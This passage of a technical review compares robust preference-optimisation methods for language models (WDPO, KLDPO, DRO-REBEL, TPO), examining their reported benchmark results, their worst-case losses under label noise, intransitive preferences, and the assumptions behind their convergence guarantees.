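Sahu and Wells repeated the five-objective test with the same 1-billion-parameter model and 128 test prompts. DPO and plain REBEL dropped noticeably on the unseen objectives (honesty, coherence and the overall score), WDPO and KLDPO recovered some of the loss, and the three robust REBEL variants did best. The paper again presents these results as radar charts. It describes the training labels inconsistently, mentioning both equally weighted objectives and a mixing weight of 0.1. It gives the radii for the emotion runs only as part of "shared experiment settings", so readers would need the code to find the size of the ambiguity sets.

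### Tests with published numbers

In a different experiment, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM's overall score to pick the best and worst of ten responses to each prompt. They then tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of capability benchmarks.

| Model | Method | Instruction following | Maths | Multi-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | DPO | 0.48 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
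| | KLDPO, $\tau=0.05$ | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| | WDPO, $\rho=0.01$ | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3B | DPO | 0.55 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| | KLDPO, $\tau=0.005$ | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| | WDPO, $\rho=0.005$ | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Llama 8B | DPO | 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| | KLDPO, $\tau=0.01$ | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

KLDPO has a large lead in maths at 8B, but the table omits the starting models' scores. The 8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO solves only 3% of the problems, so DPO may well have damaged it. In that case, KLDPO's lead would mean only that it did less harm. WDPO has no 8B result because it needs an extra gradient computation and the researchers lacked the computing power.

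Sahu and Wells report results from training on HelpSteer2 prompts and testing on Anthropic-HH. They count a held-out pair as a win if training raised the log-probability of the human-preferred response relative to that of the other response.

| Method | Win rate, Llama 1B | Win rate, Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| WDPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KLDPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
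| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1% | 76.9% |
| KL-REBEL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| $\chi^2$-REBEL | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The uncertainties are between 1.1 and 1.6 points, so the ranking among the three robust REBEL variants is unreliable. Their lead of 4 to 5 points over DPO is more convincing. The table's caption states that all REBEL variants beat all DPO variants, but plain REBEL is slightly behind KLDPO at both sizes. The metric also measures only how the models rank existing responses, not the quality of the responses they write. It is also unclear whether Anthropic-HH was used for training. The main text says it was not, but the appendix describes setting aside a small test set and using the remaining pairs for training.

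Whether these methods drew fresh responses during training matters for comparing them with MO-ODPO. WDPO and KLDPO did not, because Xu and colleagues generated each dataset once from the starting model. DRO-REBEL did in the emotion test, with 64 new pairs in each of 40 rounds, and so did the DPO baselines. For the ArmoRM test, Sahu and Wells write that the "current policy" produced the responses but give no schedule for resampling. In the Anthropic-HH experiment, they built one pair per prompt and then drew at random from a training set, which seems closer to offline training. The evidence for DRO-REBEL as an online method therefore comes mainly from the emotion test, which used GPT-2 and about 2,560 pairs.

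### Uncertainty at three levels

WDPO and KLDPO use a single radius for all kinds of change, while Jian and Yang's TPO uses separate radii for changes in groups, prompts and labels.

The group radius limits the total variation distance from the training proportions. With groups of 70% and 30% and a radius of 0.2, the adversary can go as far as 50/50. For prompts, the adversary perturbs the prompt's embedding, much as in WDPO. For labels, it may change the probability of each label by up to $\rho^S$. If the DPO logit on a labelled pair is $m$, the worst-case loss works out as

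$$-\log\sigma(m) + \rho^S \max(m,\, 0).$$

The loss penalises large margins on pairs that the model ranks correctly. With $\rho^S=0.1$, it is lowest when the model favours the preferred response by 90% to 10%. This is the same as label smoothing with a flip rate of 0.1, except that wrongly ranked pairs are not smoothed.

When the prompt and label radii are zero, TPO reduces to worst-case weighting of groups. TPO is an offline method that trains on fixed responses, so it can't deal with a model that drifts away from its data. It also needs group labels. Jian and Yang report that TPO is better than or competitive with DPO and earlier robust versions on several kinds of shift.

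Separate radii let a developer plan for new prompts without also assuming unreliable labels. But the adversary can use all three radii in full at the same time, and real changes are unlikely to be at their worst in every respect at once.

### Preferences that no reward can rank

All of these methods assume that the labels reflect an underlying reward, which requires transitive preferences. A mixture of groups can have intransitive preferences even when each group's own preferences are transitive. Suppose three groups of equal size rank three responses as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, so no set of rewards can fit all three majorities.

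Nash alignment methods drop the reward and look for a model that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other model. Here, that model gives each of the three responses a third of the time. If the groups shift to 60%, 20% and 20%, the cycle disappears and the solution switches abruptly to a model that always gives A.

A robust version would look for a model with a good guaranteed win rate under both mixtures. Giving each of the three responses equally often wins only 37% of the time against its strongest opponent after the shift, and always giving A wins only 33% of the time before it. Giving A 60% of the time and the others 20% each guarantees a 42% win rate in both cases. Mandal and colleagues suggested robust versions of two such methods, Nash-MD and Self-Play Preference Optimization, as future work.

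### Whether worst-case training is too cautious

A pair can have a high loss because it represents an under-served minority or because its label is wrong, and we can't distinguish the two cases from the loss alone. Worst-case training gives high-loss pairs more weight in both cases, while Dr. DPO gives them less. For the three losses in the KLDPO table, Dr. DPO at its default setting would give the highest-loss pair 15% of the weight, compared with 58% for KLDPO at $\tau=1$.

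To see what this does to learning, suppose all pairs are alike and 10% of the labels are flipped. When the model gives the better response a 90% preference, each flipped pair gets nine times the weight of a correct one at $\tau=1$, so the flipped tenth has half the total weight. If training treats the weights as fixed within each step, it settles at the following points:

| Method | Preference for the better response | Log-ratio gap at $\beta = 0.01$ |
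|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90% | 220 |
| KLDPO, $\tau = 1$ | 75% | 110 |
| KLDPO, $\tau = 0.1$ | 55% | 20 |
| KLDPO, $\tau = 0.005$ | 50.3% | 1.1 |

At the smallest temperature, the model barely learns a preference that 90% of the labels support. This may also be why KLDPO did well on the capability benchmarks, since a log-ratio gap of about 1 keeps the model close to its starting point. Any similar pairs with opposing labels would have that effect, even if no labels had been flipped.

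DRO-REBEL has no labels to flip, but errors in its rewards cause a related problem. Suppose a reward model overrates one kind of response by 0.9 in a tenth of cases and underrates it by 0.1 in the rest. The average error is zero, so ordinary regression gives the right value. A regression that minimises the largest error gives the midpoint between the two extremes, which is 0.4 too high.

One reply is that label noise and preference shift are different problems, which is how Xu and colleagues distinguish their work from Dr. DPO. The distinction fairly describes their aims, but real preference data contain both problems. A more practical reply is to keep the ambiguity set small. In Mandal and colleagues' reward models, radii up to 0.2 did little harm overall, while 0.4 did severe harm. However, a developer has to choose the radius before seeing the shift, and cannot tell from the original data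 how large the shift will be.

Restricting the adversary seems the most promising answer. When it can re-weight only whole groups, one flipped label has little influence, and noise that affects all groups equally hardly changes their ranking, though a group with noisier labels would still get too much weight. TPO can combine this restriction with a small label radius, and DPO-PRO lets the adversary change only label probabilities. A developer could also correct each group's loss for a known flip rate, as rDPO does, before comparing the groups. None of these experiments combined artificial label flips with a change in prompts or users, so it is unclear how much protection remains when both are present.

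### What the theorems assume

The guarantees for WDPO, KLDPO and TPO apply to log-linear models, in which a fixed set of features determines every response's probability. They also require coverage, which means that the training pairs must differ in every direction of the feature space under every distribution in the ambiguity set. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this requirement is moderately restrictive. It is harder to satisfy with a larger ambiguity set, which can include distributions with few pairs that differ in a particular direction.

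Under these conditions, the parameter error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ pairs, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data, instead of four times as much. For TPO, $n$ is the size of the smallest group, so if that group has 500 pairs, enlarging the other groups doesn't improve the guarantee.

The constants are a bigger obstacle. WDPO's bound on the squared error is

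$$\frac{1}{\gamma\lambda}\sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\lambda$ measures coverage, $\delta$ is the allowed chance of failure, $K$ is the largest possible loss and $\gamma$ is at most $\beta^2/4$. At $\beta=0.01$, $\gamma$ is only 0.000025. With parameters of length at most 1, $\lambda=1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the bound rules nothing out until there are about 1.5 billion pairs.

Sahu and Wells also found a gap in the proof. The proof shows that the measured loss is close to the true loss for a model chosen in advance, but then applies this result to the model that training selected from the same data. Their own proofs cover all models at once. Under further technical conditions, they bring the error for the Wasserstein and KL versions of REBEL back to $n^{-1/2}$, and conclude that robustness does not make the error shrink more slowly as data grows. They only conjecture this faster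 rate for the $\chi^2$ version, which did best in their experiments.

Their coverage condition has to hold in every round, for responses sampled from the current model. Online training tends to violate it, because the model's responses become more alike. In the earlier example with two possible responses, a log-probability gap of 3 makes pairs containing both responses 5.5 times rarer than when the two are equally likely. If no other pairs differ along the same direction, coverage falls by the same factor, and the Wasserstein bound becomes about 30 times looser because it depends on the square of coverage.

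Mandal and colleagues tested re-weighted PPO, but they prove convergence for a different algorithm, a robust natural policy gradient, which rescales each update by the model's sensitivity to its parameters.

WDPO's gradient penalty relies on an approximation that holds when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of preference pairs. This suits uncertainty from a finite sample, but a change in users or prompts does not get smaller when the developer collects more of the old data. With 10,000 pairs, $1/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.01, about the radius that Xu and colleagues used. If the number of pairs rose to a million, the radius would be 0.001 and the protection against a real shift would be ten times weaker.
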